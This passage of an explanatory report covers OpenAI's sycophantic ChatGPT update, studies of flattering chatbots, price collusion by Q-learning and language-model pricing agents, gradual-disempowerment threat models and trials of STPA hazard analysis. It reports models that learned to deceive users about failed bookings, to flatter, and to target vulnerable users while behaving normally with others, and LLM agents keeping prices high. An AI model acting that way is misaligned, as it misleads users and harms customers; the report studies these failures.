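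### Warnings before the release

A researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

The most specific warning was *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a small model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with the rest. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy.

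The researchers used artificial users and chose situations where they expected trouble, so the experiment can't show how common such behaviour would be in practice. But it gave OpenAI a good reason to check what its model had learned from ratings before releasing it.

### What the release checks found

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None of them tracked sycophancy |
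| Safety tests | Good enough to proceed | They mainly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users liked the new version | It measured approval |
| Hands-on testing by experts | The model "felt" slightly off | No rule gave their doubts the power to block a launch |

In the user trial, the new version, called HH, performed best of a handful of candidates. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

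The accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results. Either way, the people who made the decision knew that experienced testers had doubts.

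They had to weigh those doubts against favorable metrics and had no rule for what to do when the two conflicted. OpenAI says it launched the update because of the positive signals from users in the trial. The company had also come to treat the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT as an important measure of success.

The numbers from OpenAI's user trials were weaker evidence than they looked. The trials count thumbs ratings, and the update had been trained partly on such ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. As in the social media experiments, the average could also hide severe harm to a few people. If an update makes 98 users better off by 0.1 points on some scale and two users worse off by 3 points, the average still rises.

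OpenAI could have exposed the problem by giving the old and new models a hundred plainly bad plans and counting how many each one praised. Users ran an informal version of this test as soon as they got the update. But the count might not have stopped the launch unless someone had decided before the test which results should stop it and who had the authority to do so.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

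The promise to block launches matters most because it gives testers' doubts some weight. But OpenAI's post sets no threshold for stopping a release and doesn't name anyone who can, so a manager under pressure could still decide that the doubts weren't serious enough. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

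By September 2026, OpenAI required some models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use them widely, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI introduced this rule mainly because of the model's hacking abilities, but a rule of this kind was missing in April 2025. The company also tests whether its models encourage emotional reliance in users under 18, and reports that GPT-6 Astra does better on this than its predecessor.

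### What flattering replies do to users

Some of the best evidence comes from three experiments with 2,405 Americans in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, the people whose actions were endorsed felt about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

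The other AI disapproved of the user, so its criticism may explain some of the difference. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral comparison because they found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a flattering AI with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or took part without any AI. The flattering group reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but did not spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make users blame the other person in a conflict any more than a neutral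 one did. These results suggest a smaller effect than the comparison with a disapproving AI did.

Warning users does little to protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a flattering AI about a conflict. Some saw a banner warning that the AI might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner reduced their trust in the AI, but did not reliably make them feel less in the right or more willing to make amends. Legislators are considering labels for chatbots. The simplest kind, which only says that the chatbot is AI, had no detectable effect.

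Flattery is harder to link to the most severe harms. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found almost 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. Case reports cannot show what would have happened with a less agreeable chatbot, and the April update was in general use for only a few days. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites a finding that people talked longer when a chatbot endorsed their delusions. But people with stronger delusions may both talk longer and draw more endorsements.

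### How much newer models flatter

In the study by Cheng and colleagues, 11 models, including GPT-4o, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51% of posts where Reddit users had judged the writer in the wrong.

Later models have done better than GPT-4o on one test of sycophancy and worse on another. On OpenAI's own test, the sycophancy score fell from 14.5 for GPT-4o to 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*. But in Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*, a small comparison from April 2026, the newer GPT-5.2 was sycophantic in 53% of cases and GPT-4o in 34%. With 100 cases each, chance would rarely produce so large a gap.

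To measure sycophancy, Anthropic sampled conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. A classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back and speak frankly. According to results quoted by Willison (2026), 9% of these conversations included sycophantic behaviour, but the rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. For a later model, Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported a marked improvement in sycophancy but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging.

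### Is it wrong to give people what they like?

OpenAI builds ChatGPT for its users, and their approval is a reasonable goal. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI also pointed out that no single default personality can suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. When the less flattering GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users said they felt they had lost a friend. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. These participants tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Adults are free to prefer a sympathetic listener to a critic, and OpenAI now lets them choose between personalities.

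This is a good argument for offering a flattering personality to people who ask for one. It is a weaker defence of the April update, in which OpenAI changed everyone's default without properly explaining the change to users. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the flattering AI as "objective" or "honest", so many people may not realise that they are choosing flattery.

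Researchers also disagree about what counts as flattery. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false belief. Cheng and colleagues also count a reply such as "You did what's right for you" to someone who fears they did something wrong, which others might regard as kindness. Researchers often have no correct answer to check such a reply against, so the rate they measure depends on whose judgement they use as the standard.

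A reply can be warm without being flattering. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone and the content of the replies, and a friendly tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. But developers may find warmth and flattery hard to separate in training. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on replies rewritten to sound warmer. The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals, and 11 points more often when the user stated a false belief. Training three of the models on cold versions of the same conversations did not consistently reduce accuracy.

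The warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. The gap between the warm and original models was widest, at 12.1 points, when users expressed both an emotion and a false belief. Developers of a warm chatbot should therefore test it with users who are both upset and mistaken.

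## Harm from many systems that each work: pricing programs and loss of human influence

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days because it controlled the whole product. Nobody has that control when programs belonging to different companies cause harm together. Pricing software is the best-studied example of this kind of component interaction accident. Two competing firms can each install a program that maximises profit, as its owner wants, and the customers of both can end up paying more than they would under ordinary competition.

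### How two programs learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. Under ordinary competition both firms would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.9. A separate program set each firm's price, choosing from 15 prices that ranged from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate. Each program's only reward was its own firm's profit.

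Both programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the long-run profit from charging price *a* in situation *s*. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so there were 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updates one entry:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [π + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

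Here π is the profit the program has just earned, *s*′ is the new situation, and the maximum is taken over the prices *a*′ it could charge next. α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, less often over time.

The researchers measured the profit gain, Δ = (π − *N*)/(*M* − *N*), where π is now the average profit per firm after learning, *N* is the profit per firm under competition and *M* is the profit per firm under monopoly. If firms would earn 20 each under competition and 30 each under monopoly, firms that earn 28.5 each have a profit gain of 0.85. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of settings, and the average gain was between 0.70 and 0.90.

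To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers waited until learning had ended and then forced one program to cut its price for one period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price to about 1.54. Prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. More than 95% of the time, the program that cut its price first lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut.

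An example with invented profits shows why a brief punishment is enough.

| Period | Profit from keeping the high price | Profit from cutting it once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 onward | 10 | 10 |

The price cut brings in 3 extra in profit, then loses 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 over the next three periods. If each period's profit counts for 95% as much as the previous period's (δ = 0.95), the later losses are worth 5.5, so the cut is unprofitable. With δ = 0.35, they are worth only 1.3, so the cut is profitable. The simulations showed much the same pattern, with the profit gain falling to 0.16 at δ = 0.35. The gain was also small when the programs had no memory and so could not respond to a price cut. It was 0.64 with three firms instead of two, and 0.56 with four.

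At the middle of the range of settings, learning took an average of 850,000 periods, or more than a century for a shop that changes its price 22 times a day. The programs began raising prices much earlier, though, and a vendor could train them in a simulation before selling them.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to stations' margins. They did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they treated sudden changes in how a station set its prices as signs of adoption. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread. Stations that adopt may differ from those that don't, for example because they expect better business, so the researchers used the part of adoption that followed from decisions at a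 brand's headquarters.

Margins rose only at stations that had local competitors. Assad and colleagues put the rise at 9% in an early version of the study. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did.

If the software had simply been better at judging demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. The pattern fits programs that learn not to undercut each other, although the researchers could not check this because they never saw the code. Given this pattern, a trial at one station would have looked harmless. The vendor could have run the program against copies of itself to find out what happens to prices in a town where every station uses it.

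### Language models as price-setters

A language model can set prices without a long training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of models into the same kind of market and told each one, in everyday language, to maximise long-term profit. The instructions did not mention retaliation or suggest that price wars were bad. The models quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level, and the result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2.

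Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected the firms' profits. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price might sell more units. Prices were too high with both, but with the first version the firms earned nearly as much as a monopoly would. A shop owner who wrote either version would have no reason to suspect that it affected competition.

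The models wrote down their reasoning before choosing a price, so the researchers could test whether changing the reasoning changed the price. They reset a session to an earlier point, replaced the model's reasoning with a passage from another session about avoiding price wars, and let the model continue. The model then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars is at least part of the cause of the high prices. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studied a market where firms choose how much of several goods to sell instead of setting prices, and found that language models divided the market between them.

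Firms are adopting such tools. Fish and colleagues cite research finding that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That difference in markup growth may be partly due to the kinds of firms that adopt AI pricing.

### Strategy or poor learning?

A program can also charge too much because it learned badly and never discovered that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier simulation in which programs without memory held back even more output, and so raised prices even further, than programs that could remember and punish. They forced price cuts in their own study to try to rule out bad learning as the explanation.

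Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, think the test does not rule it out. They reproduced the high prices and the apparent punishment, then switched learning off and examined the finished programs. They conclude that the return to high prices after a forced cut does not by itself show what mechanism is at work, and that the supposed punishment deters only price cuts no profit-maximiser would choose. On their account, prices stay high because the programs never try a profitable cut.

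The original data are partly consistent with this. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, both programs responded optimally to each other in only about half the sessions. In the others, the programs fell only slightly short, with an average loss of 0.2%. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a newer kind of algorithm that can reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. Punishment made one-period price cuts unprofitable in 36% of simulations. In the rest, a cut would typically have increased profit by hundredths of a percent, which few firms would notice.

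Customers pay the same whether high prices come from poor learning or from strategy, but the remedy depends on which it is. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learners can lock in high prices forever without punishment, so a regulator who tests only for punishment would miss some cases. It also cites research in which programs priced competitively once they estimated what other prices would have earned. Better software may lower prices if poor learning is the cause, but it may keep them high more reliably if the cause is strategy. The experiments with language models point toward strategy, while the German data fit both explanations. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) states that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices, so the dispute over Q-learning may have limited relevance to what customers pay.

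### What the law covers in 2026

American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices, but it does not prohibit high prices themselves. Firms whose programs arrive at high prices without communicating generally break no law, so the simulated firms would probably have been acting legally.

The court cases so far instead concern a shared vendor that collects private data from competing firms and recommends prices to all of them. In November 2025 the Justice Department settled a civil case against one such vendor, RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage may now use only rental data at least twelve months old, and a court-appointed monitor supervises it. Daniel Glad, who leads the department's criminal antitrust enforcement, explained its view of such cases in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. He described the vendor as the hub of a wheel and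 its customers as the spokes, and said the case depends on the rim, an agreement among the competitors themselves. He said criminal charges were possible where prosecutors can prove an agreement, and that "The model did it" is no defence. No court has yet tested criminal law on pricing algorithms, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools*.

In July 2026 a federal appeals court made it easier to bring civil claims over shared pricing programs. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), hotel guests allege that competing Atlantic City casino-hotels sent current prices and occupancy figures to the same pricing program and accepted its recommendations 90% of the time. A lower court had dismissed the case because it saw no agreement among the hotels themselves, which is the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The Third Circuit reversed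 the dismissal but repeated that parallel pricing alone does not show an agreement. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let such a claim proceed. Another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar Las Vegas case less than a year earlier, though Foley & Lardner's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Hotel Casinos* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs there had dropped the hub-and-spoke claim.

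Some states have gone further for housing. New York prohibits landlords from setting rents with algorithms that analyse data from several landlords, even if the data are public, as Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* explains. Connecticut's law exempts public data about competitors. The programs in the simulations used only public prices, so a law like New York's might apply to them, but one like Connecticut's would not. RealPage has challenged the New York law as a violation of free speech.

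Germany instead regulated the timing of price increases. Since 1 April 2026, petrol stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. Before that, the price of petrol had changed up to 22 times a day on average, according to the German Federal Government's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*. The first evaluation, *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026), found that margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no significant effect on diesel. A station that cannot raise its price again until the next day may have reason to set a high price at noon. These are early figures from an energy crisis, but they suggest that a rule for the whole market can also have unintended effects.

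### From high prices to lost influence

Two well-known scenarios extend this pattern to society as a whole. In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Reducing reported crimes is easier to measure than preventing crime, and persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them work out what is true. Machine learning makes the measurable goals much easier to achieve, because it can try huge numbers of strategies and keep whatever works. Complaints to the police might then fall because a system has learned to suppress them.

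Christiano expects people to notice such problems at first and to fix them with better proxies and special rules. As the systems grow more complex, he expects the fixes to become too hard for people to work out by reasoning, so they too will have to be found by trial and error aimed at something measurable. People may be getting richer meanwhile, and there may be no moment when most of them agree that things have gone wrong.

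In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that dependence on people, more than voting or boycotts, has kept economies, states and cultures roughly in line with what people want. Anyone in a rich country can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to be paid, and because customers have money, mostly from their own work. States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and willing participants. Ideas that ruin the communities holding them tend to die out with those communities. If AI replaces people in most roles, this dependence ends. That can happen even if no AI system seeks power and each does exactly what its owner asked.

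The steps of the combined argument differ greatly in how much supports them.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Organisations train systems toward measurable targets | Ordinary practice |
| Strong optimisation pulls the target away from the aim | Measured in single systems, such as the boat-racing program and Facebook's ranking |
| Systems that each work cause harm together | Measured in simulated markets, probable at German petrol stations |
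| Competition forces reluctant organisations to adopt AI | Partial: adoption is growing, but few studies show that firms had no choice |
| AI replaces people in most paid work | A forecast; earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people other work |
| Institutions that no longer need people stop serving them | An argument from history, mainly about why states extended education and political rights |
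| Economy, state and culture weaken each other's corrections | An argument from incentives, with corporate lobbying as a small-scale example |
| People lose their influence for good | None |

The first three steps already cause harm, such as the 28% increase in petrol margins. The catastrophe depends on the last four steps, which are supported by forecasts and arguments.

### Would people notice and stop it?

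People notice harm and correct it. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, and Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in under three years. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and people who become alarmed might well interrupt it.

Christiano could reply that both corrections were easy because one company owned the system and could measure the harm. German legislators also noticed a problem with petrol prices, but their correction seems to have raised margins. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated their work. He worries that by the time anyone wants to reverse the change, almost everyone who does anything will be one of those employees and will not want it reversed. This is a reason to correct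 problems early, but it does not show that people will fail to do so.

Institutions could also adapt. A government can tax AI companies and share out the money, and citizens can own shares in them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay prosperous this way for a long time, but they call it relative disempowerment because people would still be losing their say in what the economy produces. Their claim that a state living on taxes from AI would have little reason to represent its citizens is more doubtful. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. But those democracies still need everybody else to work, so this doesn't show what would happen if nobody did.

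The most hopeful reply is that AI will also help people protect their own interests. A trustworthy assistant could explain a new law to a voter, spot an attempt at manipulation or find a cheaper petrol station, and millions of assistants could help their users to organise. This would weaken Christiano's scenario considerably, since much of it relies on people being unable to see what is going on. It would do less to prevent harm from competition. The language models in the pricing experiments followed their instructions, and customers paid higher prices as a result. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough, and the pricing evidence supports them on that narrower point.

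### Who could do the hazard analysis?

If a vendor of pricing software carries out an STPA and draws the boundary around the parts it controls, it will leave out the rival's program, and with it the hazard. Somebody else has to draw the control structure for the whole market. For German petrol, the candidates are these:

| Controller | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Station owner | Own sales, nearby prices | Own software and settings |
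| Software vendor | How its customers' stations perform | The program's target and its tests |
| Federal Cartel Office | Prices across the country | Can act against abusive prices |
| Parliament | What others report to it | The rules for everyone |

The Cartel Office is the obvious choice, because it sees the whole market and has some power to act. Drawing the diagram would also show what feedback it lacks. Researchers had to guess from price jumps which stations used pricing software, so a first step might be to require stations to report which program they use. In online shopping, the marketplace could play the Cartel Office's role. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) examines whether a market institution can be designed to disrupt the pattern that keeps prices high.

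Nobody has a comparable position for the loss of human influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread over many agents. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how societies adopt AI and whether they meet people's basic needs. That work would fall mostly to governments. But in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, governments are among the institutions that drift, so an analyst would have to treat them as a possible source of the hazard as well as its main controller.

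AI developers might act together to slow AI development, but they would risk being accused of collusion. In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their models (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Whatever the merits of that claim, companies have good reason to seek a government's permission before coordinating.

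Even with no one in charge of the whole, a tax office, hospital group or court system can draw its own control structure and estimate how long it could keep operating without its AI systems. If that time gets shorter every year, the people who run it are losing the ability to reverse their decision to use AI, even if every system meets its targets.

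## Trials of whether hazard analysis finds these problems in advance

A company analysing its own systems with STPA has to spare skilled staff for weeks, so it needs reason to expect they will find dangers they would otherwise miss. The analysis of PocketOS doesn't provide one, because it started from a known outage. Good evidence would come from analysts who found a danger before it did harm, or at least without knowing that it had. Their analysis would also have to reveal more dangers than other people could find with another method in the same time, cost less than the harm it prevented, and not produce so many false leads that the real dangers were hard to spot.

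False leads matter because anyone can catch every danger by listing everything imaginable. If a system has 10 real flaws and engineers need an hour to check each item on an analyst's list, checking the real flaws takes 10 hours, and each false lead adds another hour.

| | Items on the list | Real flaws among them | Share of all real flaws | Hours of checking per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 20 | 8 | 80% | 2.5 |
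| Long list | 400 | 9 | 90% | 44 |

If a study reported only the share of flaws found, a longer list of suspected flaws would score better. Nobody knows how many flaws a system has, so researchers often take a system that has already had an accident, hide the accident from the analysts, and see whether they find its cause.

### Google's trial

Google has used STPA on its software since 2020, as Klein, Holthaus and Barroso report in *STPA for Software Systems* (2025). Its reliability engineers had mostly learned from outages, writing a report on each and fixing the wider problem behind it. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss of Google argue that this approach is limited because engineers who prevent most outages have few to learn from, and because some losses, such as destroyed data, must not happen even once.

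The main example is a significant outage at Google in 2021. Google gives each internal service a quota of computing resources, and a program called the quota rightsizer reduces any quota that a service consistently leaves partly unused. The rightsizer received a figure that greatly understated a critical service's usage, so it calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. Google's engineers had built in a delay of several weeks before such a cut took effect, so that somebody could step in if the number was wrong, but the system sent no notice that a cut was pending. When the delay ended, the cut took effect and caused the outage.

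The rightsizer handled the number it received as its designers intended. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, by Holthaus, describes what seems to be the same outage and gives the delay as 30 days. Holthaus writes that some indicators showed the coming cut, but no engineer was monitoring them. Railway has a similar safeguard, a 48-hour delay on deletions, but it emails the customer a link for restoring the data.

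This example illustrates STPA well but does not test it, because Falzone and Sloss chose it knowing how it ended. Klein and colleagues describe a flaw in Google Maps that is better evidence, because Google's engineers found it in a design document before it caused an incident. An outside organisation regularly sends Google a list of closed roads. The planned program would compare each new list with the previous one and send commands to Google Maps for only the differences. The table shows what happens if one of those commands has no effect.

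| List | Roads closed | Command to Google Maps | Closures that users see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I-95, 14th Street | | I-95, 14th Street |
| 2 | I-95, 14th Street, 25th Street | Close 25th Street (has no effect) | I-95, 14th Street |
| 3 | 14th Street, 25th Street | Reopen I-95 | 14th Street |

From the third list on, 25th Street is in both the old and the new list, so the program never tries to close it again. Drivers would keep getting directions through the closed street until it reopened. The engineers' revised diagram includes the feedback the program needs about what Google Maps shows.

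Klein and colleagues conclude that "this incident never happened" because of STPA. That is plausible, but testers or an FMEA might also have caught the flaw. In an FMEA, an analyst who writes down "command to Google Maps gets lost" must also record the effect of that failure, and a careful one would notice that the program never repeats the command.

The analysis took 26 engineer-hours, and Klein and colleagues estimate that fixing the flaw after release would have taken months. If that means three months of one engineer's work, or about 500 hours, the method saves time overall as long as at least one analysis in 19 finds a flaw of this kind. Klein and colleagues do not report how many analyses found nothing important.

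In a talk on AI safety, *STPA & AI Control*, Mylius (2025) says that Google ran a pilot in which two engineers applied STPA part time for five months, and that they thought their results could have prevented several serious incidents. (The transcript has "for serious incidents", probably a mishearing of "four".) Google's own articles by Falzone and Sloss and by Holthaus do not mention this pilot, nor do the slides by Klein and colleagues. Falzone and Sloss write that each analysis took "engineer-weeks" and that Google has found hundreds of scenarios in total. If part time means half time, the pilot took about 22 engineer-weeks, so the accounts are compatible, but Google's articles do not confirm the number of incidents.

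Even a confirmed number would be hard to interpret. Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps*, a blog post on reliability, criticises the habit of asking how many past incidents a new technique would have prevented. People treat the answer as a fixed percentage improvement, although reliability work only changes the odds. The person answering also already knows what each incident was.

Holthaus acknowledges that the method was hard to spread within Google. Registration for a three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came. Attendees enjoyed it, but most did not then try STPA on their own systems. An earlier two-day course had taught only how to draw control structures, and two days was too short even for that. The 26 hours spent on the Google Maps analysis therefore exclude the considerable time it takes to train someone to do such an analysis.

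### Tests that hid the outcome

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), the inventor of STPA acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons of STPA and HAZOP exist. The one she considers best concerns a unit that removes carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. A qualified HAZOP team analysed the unit before it went into operation and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. One contributing cause, which the team had missed, was that a valve supplying seal gas had to close whenever the methanator, another part of the plant, shut down.

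An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire then analysed the same design, using only information from before the plant started up. It identified the causes and the right corrective actions. The team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team, took less than half as long, and was less familiar with the plant.

John Thomas, Leveson's co-author on the STPA handbook, describes another blind test in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018). It used a pump that injects water into a nuclear reactor in an emergency. A steam turbine drives the pump, and a controller adjusts the turbine's speed by opening and closing a valve. In a real event, the turbine apparently sped up before the controller had received its start signal, although no component had failed. The analysis identified the danger that the controller would open the valve further when the turbine was already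 too fast. One of the 14 possible causes it listed was a start signal that comes too late because somebody has set a switch wrongly.

Thomas has also run larger exercises for regulators. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), 59 staff took part in seminars and workshops, which he describes in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021). In the workshops, randomly assigned groups of two to eight worked from descriptions of two real nuclear systems. They learned about the systems' known flaws only after handing in their results. Every group found real flaws that the original designers and reviewers had overlooked or not taken seriously enough.

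*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports similar results from about 20 experts at aviation authorities and NASA, who analysed real aircraft systems without knowing what had gone wrong with them.

These exercises show that newcomers using STPA can find real flaws when they can ask an expert for help. But neither report gives the number of flaws that participants missed or the number of false ones they listed, and neither exercise had a comparison group that spent the same time on FMEA or HAZOP. Much of the aviation report consists of survey answers. All the participants who answered thought STPA offered more than current practice, but people who have just learned a method from an enthusiastic expert may well say so.

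### Why the older methods could not win

Most of these tests also have a weakness in how the organisers chose the systems. The NRC and aviation exercises used systems with flaws that earlier reviewers had overlooked, and the fertiliser comparison used a plant where the HAZOP team had already missed a cause of the fire. In such a test, STPA could only match the older method's failure or improve on it.

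An example with invented numbers shows how much this can distort the result. Two methods each find 80% of all flaws, independently of each other. Out of 500 flaws, the older method misses 100. If researchers build a test from those 100, the newer method finds 80 of them and the older one finds none. A test built from the 100 flaws that the newer method misses would reverse the result.

The blind tests therefore show only that a second analysis, by different people using a different method, can find serious flaws that the first one missed. This is a weaker conclusion than the one their organisers draw. Leveson has a good reply for the fertiliser plant, because the HAZOP team was experienced and the larger of the two, its work had been independently reviewed, and it still overlooked missing logic in the automation. One would expect a search for deviations to miss that kind of flaw, but a single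 plant is too few to tell how often this happens.

A fairer test would include flaws that the older methods caught, and would give each method to several teams so that one brilliant or careless team could not decide the result. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has sponsored a similar study of methods for predicting human error. Several teams used different methods to predict how control-room crews would handle emergencies. Real crews then faced those emergencies in a simulator at Halden in Norway, and independent experts compared the predictions with what the crews did. A software company could run a similar test by having teams analyse a new service before launch, sealing their lists of predicted problems, and comparing them with the incidents of the next two years.

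### Nuclear plants, a spacecraft and missile defence

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) compared how well five hazard analysis methods work for the digital systems that control nuclear plants. Idaho National Laboratory lists the methods as FMEA, fault tree analysis, HAZOP, STPA and purpose graph analysis. *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees*, by Williams and Clark, reports that EPRI concluded no single method, in its current form, could deal with all the hazards of such systems. STPA and fault tree analysis each did well on EPRI's criteria, and a combination of the two did better.

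Thomas's NRC report cites EPRI's study as independent evidence that STPA can work better than the older methods. The study may not have been fully independent of STPA's developers. When EPRI presented the research to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), the transcript listed a John Thomas among EPRI's four representatives.

The most sceptical result comes from *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025), which analysed a backup cooling system for spent fuel at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. If the normal cooling fails, operators open valves by hand and start a pump to replace the water that boils away. The plant already had a list of four operator errors and an FMEA covering 27 components and 40 ways they could fail.

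Koivisto found all 40 failure modes with STPA and described the human errors in more detail. For example, the plant's existing model gives a single probability that operators will fail to notice that they need the system or fail to operate it. The STPA includes specific mistakes, such as connecting the pump to an empty tank because of wrong instructions. He still concluded that the benefits did not justify using STPA for the plant's risk assessment, given the extra time it took. He thought FMEA was probably more effective for failures of single components.

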